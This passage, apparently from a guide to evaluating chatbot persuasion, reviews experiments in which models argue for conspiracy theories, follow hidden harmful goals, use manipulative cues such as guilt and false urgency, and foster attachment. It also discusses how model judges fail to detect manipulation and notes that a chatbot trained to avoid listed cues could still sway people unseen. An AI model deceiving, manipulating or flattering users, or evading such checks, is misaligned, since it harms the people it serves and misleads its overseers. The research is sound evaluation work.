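Averages also hide the fact that large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth. In the same experiment, arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. The model persuaded many people that a false theory might be partly true, but it was better at getting people to abandon one altogether.

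The instruction to be accurate cut the share of false claims in arguments for the theories from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the model never really argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out the context. A road-pricing chatbot could do the same by describing only the cities where a charge had worked, and checking each of its figures wouldn't reveal the problem.

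To tell how far a persuader moved people, researchers also need to know what those people would have answered alone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

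| | Correct answers | Difference from people working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

Compared with the answers people gave when working alone, Claude moved answers slightly further in the wrong direction than in the right one. People gave the answer Claude argued for 82% of the time when it was right and only 45% of the time when it was wrong, but this gap doesn't show that Claude was more persuasive when it was right, because people would have got most of the questions right without it.

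That comparison isn't quite fair either, because Claude had less room to improve people's answers than to spoil them. Of every 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without Claude, and it corrected a net 12 of them, or 41%. About 70 would have been right, and it spoiled a net 15 of those, or 22%. By this measure, Claude was more effective at moving people toward the truth than away from it. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by choosing questions that about half of people get right on their own, which leaves equal room to improve answers and to spoil them.

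People might learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps arguing for falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions such as whether an exact scale model of the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball of the same size. In one experiment, an assistant argued either for the right answer to all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all of them. The fifth question was one that the participant had confidently got right, and in both cases the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

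| Persuaded of the wrong answer to the fifth question | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers became much warier of the bad assistant. Without that feedback, four conversations full of bad arguments made no clear difference to whether people discounted its arguments in the fifth. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

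When Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments, leaving out questions where the assistant's record could have affected the result, the AI systems persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. If the systems had argued for each equally often, only about 53% of the people they persuaded would have been right. The researchers estimated that the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but 17 points among people who were 90% confident. People who know something about a subject seem better able to resist false arguments about it.

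An evaluator who recruits only undecided people, as Costello and colleagues did, may therefore underestimate the truth advantage among the wider public. The road-pricing test should include some participants who know a lot about traffic.

Equal success shows that a chatbot's ability to persuade doesn't depend on being right, so its success is no evidence that people were telling true claims from false ones. The result doesn't show that the chatbot bypassed their judgement, since they may have reasoned carefully from false claims they couldn't check.

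The test also needs a question with a true answer, and "Should the city charge drivers?" doesn't have one. The evaluator could use a factual question instead, such as whether a charge in another city shortened journeys. The chatbot would try to persuade half the participants of the true answer and the rest of the false one. The evaluator would correct the second group immediately afterwards.

### Comparing the shift with informed deliberation

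Questions about what a city should do may have no true answer, but some ways of reaching an opinion are better than others. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. The change in their answers gives an idea of what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue properly. If a chatbot moves people in much the same way, that is some evidence that its influence is healthy.

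Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared chatbots with four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of the polls' 65 proposals, which covered subjects such as taxes, climate policy, voting and how chatbots should behave. Each participant then talked with one of six AI models, which acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. A random quarter talked about travel instead of the proposals.

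For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after the AI conversations with the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and the chatbot proposals. There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel.

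Hewitt and colleagues regard this as initial evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. They also say that AI systems may change people's minds in quite different ways from deliberation, even when the results match. This is a serious problem for using the comparison to judge whether influence is undue. Suppose informed citizens would become more supportive of road pricing after deliberating. A chatbot that persuaded people with invented figures would move them in the same direction, so it would pass this test.

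Correlation is also a forgiving measure. Suppose two chatbots each discuss three proposals, with these invented results:

| Average change in support | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| Chatbot that triples every change | −3 | +6 | +15 |
| Chatbot that adds 4 points to every change | +3 | +6 | +9 |

Both chatbots' effects correlate perfectly with the poll's. The first moves people three times as far as deliberation did, and the second increases support for a proposal that people liked less after deliberating. If all three proposals would benefit the company that made the second chatbot, the correlation would conceal the bias an evaluator should be looking for. This matters for DeliberationBench because 34 of its 65 proposals concern chatbots. The six models had similar effects, which is evidence against a bias peculiar to one company,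 but they could all share a bias. An evaluator should therefore compare the size and average direction of the changes as well as their correlation.

Another of the study's results suggests that the AI conversations worked differently from deliberation. The deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties was about the same. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

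A chatbot that disagrees with a deliberative poll may still have influenced people fairly. It might have raised an important fact that the poll's briefing left out or that emerged after the poll. The researchers excluded immigration and some other subjects because the relevant information had changed too much since the polls. They recommend investigating large disagreements individually, which is more sensible than treating each one as a failure.

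The road-pricing evaluator would probably have to organise a new deliberative poll, since the plan is local. The briefing should include the strongest evidence on both sides, and people who oppose the charge should help write it. If deliberation lowered support by 3 points while the chatbot raised it by 11, the evaluator would have good reason to examine what the chatbot had left out. If deliberation also raised support by 11 points, the evaluator would know that an informed public might well reach the same view, but not whether the chatbot had persuaded people fairly.

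### Withdrawing the reason people give

A participant's explanation can be useful even if the evaluator doesn't trust it. Suppose a participant says that the congestion figures changed her mind. If they did, her support should fall when she learns that they were wrong. If it doesn't fall, perhaps something else persuaded her.

Experiments on belief perseverance show that that inference can be mistaken. Belief perseverance means continuing to hold a belief after losing the evidence that produced it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told the students they had done well or badly, regardless of how they had done, and later explained that the results were fictitious. The students' opinions of their own ability still reflected the false results.

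Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found something similar with a belief about other people. They gave 60 students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Some students read that the successful firefighter took risks, and the rest read that he was cautious. Everyone wrote an explanation of the pattern they saw. The researchers then told two-thirds of the students, chosen at random, that the evidence was fictitious and that other students had seen the opposite pattern.

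To measure what the students now believed, the researchers asked them how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in a test. The scores below are the percentage for successful firefighters minus the percentage for unsuccessful ones, so a positive score means the students believed that risk-takers make better firefighters.

| | Evidence not withdrawn | Evidence withdrawn |
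|---|---|---|
| Saw a successful risk-taker | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| Saw a successful cautious firefighter | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| Gap between the groups | 66.0 | 37.3 |

More than half of the gap remained. Another ten students, who saw neither pattern, scored 25.5 on average. If the withdrawal had worked fully, both groups should have scored close to that. The groups had only 10 or 20 students each, but the researchers found the same result on two other measures.

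These students are an awkward case for an evaluator. The researchers had randomly assigned the evidence, so they knew it had caused the difference in belief. Yet the belief outlasted the evidence, and anyone who concluded from this that the evidence had never mattered would have been wrong.

Anderson and colleagues think that people's own explanations help to keep a belief alive. A student who has worked out why a good firefighter must take risks still has that explanation after the case studies are gone. Similarly, a participant who learns that the congestion figures were false may still think that a charge would encourage people to travel at quieter times. Her support could therefore persist because:

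- the figures never affected it, and she named them because they seemed a likely cause;
- the figures changed her mind, but she has since built an explanation that no longer depends on them;
- the conversation gave her other good reasons;
- she doesn't believe the correction.

Only the first of these means her explanation was wrong, and we would hope to see the third after a fair conversation.

A fall in belief after a correction is also hard to interpret. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants whom the AI had persuaded towards a theory then learned that it had misled them, and talked with another AI that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it was before the first conversation. If the correction had only withdrawn the false evidence, belief should have returned roughly to its starting level. The second conversation evidently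 persuaded people further, and they may also have reacted to learning that the first AI had deceived them. An evaluator therefore can't use the full 19.2 points as a measure of how much the false claims had raised belief.

In the older experiments, where beliefs resisted correction, the students learned only that their evidence was worthless. The conspiracy participants instead heard a detailed case against what they had come to believe, so their result need not conflict with the older ones. An evaluator who wants to know whether the original reason for a belief mattered should take away that reason without arguing against the belief itself.

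To run a fairer version of the test, the evaluator could:

1. have the chatbot include several figures about an imaginary city, which the evaluator can honestly withdraw later;
2. ask participants which figure persuaded them most, after they have rated the plan;
3. randomly choose whether to withdraw that figure or another that people outside the test rated as equally important, without arguing against the plan;
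4. ask participants to rate the plan again.

Suppose support falls by 5 points when people learn that the figure they named was wrong and by 1 point when they learn that the other one was. The figure they named was still supporting their opinion, so their explanations were at least partly right. If support falls by 3 points either way, the evaluator learns little from which figure they named, and they may just trust the chatbot less after learning that it was wrong about something. If support doesn't fall, all four explanations for persistence remain possible.

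Giving a reason may strengthen a belief, so the evaluator could also withdraw a figure from another random group without asking them for reasons, and check whether their support falls further than that of people who were asked.

Ross and colleagues also found a way to reduce perseverance. When they told students that their results were fictitious and also explained how false impressions can survive, the students' mistaken opinions of themselves generally disappeared. The road-pricing evaluator could give the same explanation to a random half of the participants. If support fell much further in that half, the remaining support in the other half would more likely be due to perseverance than to good independent reasons. But some people might lower their ratings just to show that they had understood the explanation.

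### Reading the four tests together

A chatbot can fail one of these tests and pass another. For instance, a chatbot that lies might persuade people just as well after openly declaring its purpose, but also argue for falsehoods as persuasively as for truths.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the purpose | How much of the effect disappears when people know what the chatbot is trying to do | Whether people discounted its arguments sensibly, or whether the remaining effect is fair |
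| Argue for true and false conclusions | Whether the chatbot is more persuasive when it is right | Whether it bypassed people's reasoning or gave them false facts to reason from; anything about questions with no true answer |
| Compare with informed deliberation | Whether people move in the direction, and by the amount, that balanced information and discussion would move them | Whether the chatbot used fair methods to move them |
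| Withdraw the stated reason | Whether a person's new view still depends on the fact they cited | Whether that fact caused the original change, if the view persists |

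## Reading transcripts for manipulation

People may not know how a chatbot changed their minds, but the evaluator has a record of every word it wrote to them. Reading that record costs less than running another experiment and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Transcripts can show whether a chatbot tried to make people feel guilty or invented a deadline, which matters under any standard that judges how a chatbot persuades. But researchers have found little connection between what transcripts contain and how much people's beliefs changed.

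### How to score a conversation

Scoring usually starts from a list of manipulative cues. These are features of a message, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, that the evaluator tells raters to count as manipulative. The evaluator then needs to:

1. define each cue, with examples that count and near misses that don't;
2. have at least two people label the same replies separately, and measure how well they agree;
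3. give the definitions to a language model, known as a judge, and have it label those replies too;
4. compare the judge's labels with people's, on borderline replies as well as obvious ones;
5. run the judge on every conversation and calculate the share of replies that contain a cue.

Two people can agree about most replies without agreeing about manipulation. If each of them flags 10% of replies at random, they will still agree on 82%, mainly because they both leave most replies unflagged. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

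kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 90% of replies, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, uses the same scale.

People often disagree about what counts as manipulation, and model judges can agree with them even less. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had two team members label 100 chatbot replies, and the kappas between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. A model judge's kappas with these labelers were only 0.01 to 0.11, so the team stopped using it. *CogManip* (2026) compared human and AI scores for 1,680 dialogues. Some people gave scores anywhere from 0 to 120, while others used the scale quite differently. After the researchers adjusted for these differences,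 the human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.46. That is far too high to be due to chance, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Even a fairly accurate judge can overestimate how common a rare cue is. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the replies that contain a cue and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. (These figures are invented.) If 4% of replies contain a cue, the judge will flag 8.4%, and more than half of those flags will be wrong. If 28% contain one, it will flag 28.8%, and most of the flags will be right. An evaluator should therefore check the judge on a random sample of real replies, because a test set full of manipulation will hide this problem.

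### More cues without a clear gain in influence

Akbulut and colleagues measured both cues and effects in a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- reading one-sided information on cards that they flipped over;
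- talking with a model that had a hidden goal, but also had instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone;
- talking with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Before and after the conversation or cards, participants rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They could then act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the other experiments, they could ask to see an adviser, and could stake bonus money on their investments or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

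The judge looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, exaggerated appeals to fear, vilifying another group, making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations, so they scored only those conversations.

| Public policy | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
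|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | Not applicable | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People who strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| People who switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| People who agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The strengthening figures cover people who began neutral or on the side the model or cards favoured, and count those who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The switching figures cover people who began on the other side.

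The rate of cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the model. For switching sides, the 95% interval runs from about 3 percentage points fewer people to 9 points more, so the instructions could still have increased switching by enough to be useful to a manipulator.

The comparison is also only between more and less manipulation. If cues fell at random in 8.8% of replies, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% at the higher rate. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures, but many people who talked with the milder version must still have met one.

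In the other domains, instructions to manipulate sometimes had an effect. In finance, they raised the share of people who strengthened their view from 42% to 49%. In health, they raised that share from 50% to 59% and the share who switched sides from 41% to 55%. Nobody scored the cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear that the cues were responsible. The milder version's instructions against deceiving people may also have made it less persuasive. In health, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

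Results differed between countries too. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed significant differences. In policy and health, people in India were more willing to take action even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A test in one country could therefore be a poor guide to results in another.

### What single cues and user ratings add

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues were linked to changes in belief or behavior. In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when there were appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when a group was vilified or doubt was cast on other sources. No cue was significantly linked to what people did.

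The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the individual cues, so the links between cues and persuasion have the same weakness as a mediation analysis and don't show that guilt backfires. If the model turned to guilt when someone resisted, guilt would appear mostly in conversations with people who were hard to persuade. Similarly, people who already distrusted the news may have prompted the model to attack it and been easier to persuade for other reasons.

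Participants' ratings of the model were little help in detecting manipulation. In policy, they rated the two versions almost equally helpful (4.25 and 4.24 out of 5) and the manipulative version slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70). In health, they rated the manipulative version more helpful (3.16 compared with 2.71), perhaps because the milder one was dull and repetitive.

The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of the hard replies, experts' agreement with the judge had an alpha of 0.15, and their agreement with laypeople had an alpha of −0.05. The researchers suggest that the judge's labels reflect a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople's labels do. But 0.15 is also close to chance, and the more obvious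 lesson is that people don't share a clear idea of where manipulation begins.

The same judge scored both versions, so these errors matter less for the gap between 8.8% and 30.3% than for the links between cues and outcomes. Random labelling errors make real links look weaker.

Simulating the participants would have distorted the results further. When another model played the participant, the cue rates rose to 22.3% and 64.5%. The two versions stayed in the same order, but the apparent rate of manipulation more than doubled.

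### Detecting manipulation and predicting belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detection methods on 1,035 conversations with people in Britain and the United States. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. The researchers randomly gave the model a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial one or none. When it had a hidden goal, it could choose from 17 manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

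The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high among people whose chatbot had a harmful goal. Yet eight of the nine detection scores had almost no correlation with the size of people's belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a weak correlation of 0.14.

Shen and colleagues then asked four AI models to predict each person's second rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. These are much higher than the detectors' correlations, but the two tests differed. The predictors knew the person's first rating, which helps by itself because of ceiling effects. They also predicted the direction of the change, whereas the detectors' correlations above measure only its size, so someone the chatbot put off counted the same as someone it persuaded. The persuasiveness rating's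 correlation was still only about 0.1 when the researchers took direction into account. A fairer comparison would give the detectors the first rating too, and would include a prediction based on that rating alone.

The predictions also weren't accurate enough to replace a second rating. People moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, so guessing that nobody would move gives an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points. The errors for DeepSeek (15.6), Gemini (15.9) and Llama (16.6) were no real improvement on that guess. All four are older models, and newer ones may well do better.

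Even an accurate prediction wouldn't identify what changed the person's mind. A transcript includes the person's own replies, and one such as "I hadn't thought of that" could make a prediction much more accurate without showing which of the chatbot's words prompted it. Smith and colleagues labelled 1,927 messages from people talking with a manipulative chatbot. People who more often replied without resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. But replying without resistance might be an early sign of persuasion rather than a cause of it.

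### A hidden goal can be enough

If tactics drove the effect, a chatbot with a list of them should persuade people more than one without. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants. Each considered three imaginary situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked with a GPT-4o agent and rated the options again. The agent had three versions. The neutral one tried to help. The other two had the hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics.

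| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The list of tactics did not raise these figures, but with only about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The list did seem to affect ratings of the option that the agent was secretly promoting, which rose more with the list in the purchase scenarios but less in the emotional ones.

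"Hidden goal alone" also understates what the simpler agent was given. It had participants' personality scores, earned points for steering them towards harm, and was instructed to reason about their vulnerabilities. It may well have used flattery or pressure without being given a list of tactics. The study therefore shows that a developer can produce harmful influence without writing any tactics into the instructions, but not that conversations free of tactics are just as effective.

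### Why cues and effects come apart

A chatbot can mislead people by leaving things out, and an omission doesn't look like a manipulation cue in a transcript. The information cards in the policy experiments gave only one side of the argument, and 31% of the people who began on the other side switched. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each claim in an argument from the truth of its conclusion. Even when they required their model to use accurate arguments, it could still promote conspiracy theories.

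Raters struggle to recognise statements that are true but misleading. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, raters agreed less on these than on any other category. Persuaders used misleading statements without also using false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. This is somewhat reassuring, because outright falsehoods are easier to check, but raters who can't reliably spot misleading statements will also undercount them.

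Cues can also put people off. In the purchase scenarios run by Sabour and colleagues, 29% of participants volunteered that they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive when the agent had a list of tactics, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden goal. A clumsy appeal to guilt could make someone suspicious of everything else the chatbot tells them, and it takes up space the chatbot could have used for a better argument.

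Sometimes an improper feature of a conversation, such as false claims, accompanies persuasion without causing it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. In the most persuasive conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make information up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

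Finally, any list of cues reflects a theory of how improper influence works. Most of the eight cues in the Google DeepMind study are unpleasant, and flattery isn't among them. But when the agent in the 2025 study had a list of tactics, it most often used making people feel good, in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. It used guilt in only 2% and 5%. Shen and colleagues' list includes flattery, but also appeals to authority and hope. If the road-pricing chatbot accurately reported that transport economists favour a charge, a rater with that list could flag it as manipulative, while a rater with Google DeepMind's list would not. The two raters could give the same transcript quite different scores without either making a mistake.

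### What a cue score is good for

Cue scores are most useful for assessing process harm, since they measure the chatbot's conduct. If a standard forbids false deadlines, a transcript containing one is direct evidence of a breach, whether or not the user believed it. A developer can also run the same judge on each new version of a chatbot, without exposing anyone to manipulation, and investigate if the rate of flagged replies jumps. A person should check those replies before the developer concludes that the chatbot is manipulative.

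Transcripts can also show whether an experiment tested what it was meant to. Before comparing outcomes, Shen and colleagues had people read a sample of conversations and rate how far the chatbot pursued a hidden goal. Chatbots with a hidden goal averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and those without one averaged 1.4. If the scores had been similar, a null result would have been very weak evidence that hidden goals have no effect.

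Labels may help users as well. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For a randomly chosen group, the screen began labelling the chatbot's manipulative tactics after the third reply and explained what incentives they might serve. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal in that group, compared with 15.3 points among everyone else. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outside evaluator wouldn't normally have. The labelled group also saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, so the experiment can't show how much the individual labels contributed.

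A cue score does not measure influence in any of these uses. An evaluator who reported only the cue rates from the policy experiments would correctly say that manipulation had more than tripled, and readers would naturally assume that its effect on people had grown too. The opposite mistake, assuming that a low score means little influence, is more dangerous, because a developer could train a chatbot to avoid every cue on a list and report a score near zero while the chatbot still changed people's minds as much as before.

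To find out what a cue does, the evaluator has to assign it at random. Suppose the road-pricing evaluator gives 1,000 people a chatbot that appeals to guilt and another 1,000 a version meant to avoid those appeals. In this invented example, the first chatbot appeals to guilt in 30% of its replies and raises support by 10 points compared with the cooking chat. The second does so in 5% of its replies and raises support by 11 points. If individual changes vary as much as they did in the first round, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to 0.8 points. The evaluator should report that the first chatbot used guilt six times as often as the second, with no detectable effect on support for the plan. If the standard forbids appeals to guilt, the evaluator should also report that the first chatbot violated it, despite the lack of a detectable effect.

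## Following influence through weeks of ordinary use

The converts Lofland and Stark studied grew attached to members of the group before they accepted its doctrine, and a paid ten-minute chat is too short to reproduce that process. An evaluator has to follow people for weeks to find out whether attachment slowly changes what they believe. The first studies to do this suggest that covert political argument has very little effect, and that people become attached to friendly chatbots. Whether attachment then makes them adopt a chatbot's opinions is still largely unknown.

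### How to run a longer study

An evaluator could extend the road-pricing test like this:

1. Before anyone gets a chatbot, ask everyone about a wide range of beliefs, including beliefs about themselves and the people close to them.
2. Randomly assign the chatbot's manner, such as warm or cool, or its purpose, such as promoting road pricing or only helping.
3. Ask everyone the same questions again every week or two.
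4. Measure attachment separately from belief.
5. Take the chatbot away, and ask again some weeks later.

Regular questions give the evaluator a record of what people thought before anybody knew who would change.

Questionnaires are the usual measure of attachment. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". It also asked whether they could see themselves becoming irritable if someone stopped them from using it. Their answer is a prediction, which the evaluator can test by withdrawing the chatbot.

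The time people spend with a chatbot can reflect its tactics as much as their affection for it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, which kept people engaged for longer. Seeing who comes back after the study has ended and nobody is paying them is more informative than measuring time spent.

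Long studies also lose people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and only 439 answered again about a year later. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, tested talking avatars, including a beluga whale, that encouraged greener shopping. Half of their 576 participants didn't return after two months. People may leave because they are bored or because they are alarmed at how attached they have become, so the losses could bias the results in either direction. Paying people to stay reduces these losses, but it also keeps some people using a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned.

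### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla and two co-authors, Velez and Nikolovski, ran the most direct test of slow political persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three experiences:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

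| | Shift in attitudes | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If road-pricing ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the invented test, eight weeks of covert argument would have shifted them by about 1 point and one open conversation by about 11 points.

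The covert effect may have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers. The true covert effect could then be as high as 0.12, still only a third of the estimate for the open conversation.

An average this small could mean that covert argument hardly works, or that people rarely encountered it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that only one participant in ten ever mentioned the policy. The effect on those people would have to be about 0.34 standard deviations to produce an average of 0.034, so covert argument would have worked about as well on them as open argument. An evaluator running a similar study should therefore count how often the subject comes up. A campaigner would care mainly about the average, because a chatbot that waits for people to bring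 up economic policy can't make them do it.

The experiment is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly move public opinion on a policy by slanting a general-purpose chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of influence. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but someone in an unhappy relationship might discuss it every night. She can look up what economists think of a tax, but she can't look up whether her partner respects her. The chatbot has only her account of the relationship, and she may not talk about it with anyone else.

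The covert chatbot also argued against what people already thought. A chatbot that strengthened their existing suspicions would meet less resistance. The researchers built the covert chatbot to slip arguments into ordinary use, whereas people talk to a companion chatbot because they enjoy its company.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied attachment directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started the conversations completed the study.

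The researchers made five versions of the model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. This has an advantage over written instructions in a long study, because a user who gets tired of a cold chatbot can ask it to be friendlier. When simulated users asked for this, the steered model barely changed, while models that relied on instructions changed a lot.

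Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or British politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Thinking that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
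| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2, not significant |

For an evaluator, the most interesting result concerns the belief that AI really is conscious. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had only one session, and the warmer versions had no clear effect on this belief a month later (+0.9 points). Comparing the two studies suggests that repeated contact can change a belief that a single session does not, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the long or the short study.

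This doesn't show that attachment changed the belief. A chatbot that claims to have feelings gives people a reason, though a bad one, to think AI has feelings, and someone could accept the claim without growing fond of the chatbot. Steering the model also made it more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with users and flatter them), so the versions differed in more than friendliness.

Reliance depended more on the subject than on the chatbot's manner. People who had emotional conversations scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month. This may be partly because the questions were about whether people had acted on the AI's advice, and a debate about government policy contains little advice to act on.

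Liking and attachment diverged over time. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimated that relationship-seeking AI added one such person for every 23 who used it. But sadness rose mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, so some of these people may just have been sorry that the study was over.

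The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who didn't, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. But the warmer versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes overall than the colder ones, perhaps because some people say goodbye out of politeness however warm the AI is.

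Using a friendlier chatbot for a month made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety or general well-being. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being because people saw less of each other. Those users chose to use a companion, though, and people whose social lives were already shrinking may have been more likely to do so.

### What happens after the chatbot is gone

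The long trial by Kirk and colleagues took its last measurements in the final session, so it can't show whether the new beliefs lasted without the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting daily with a companion chatbot or playing word games, then followed up four weeks after the trial ended. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the trial had 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming. This suggests that people may keep returning to a chatbot without being emotionally attached to it, though people who would have chosen a companion for themselves might have responded differently.

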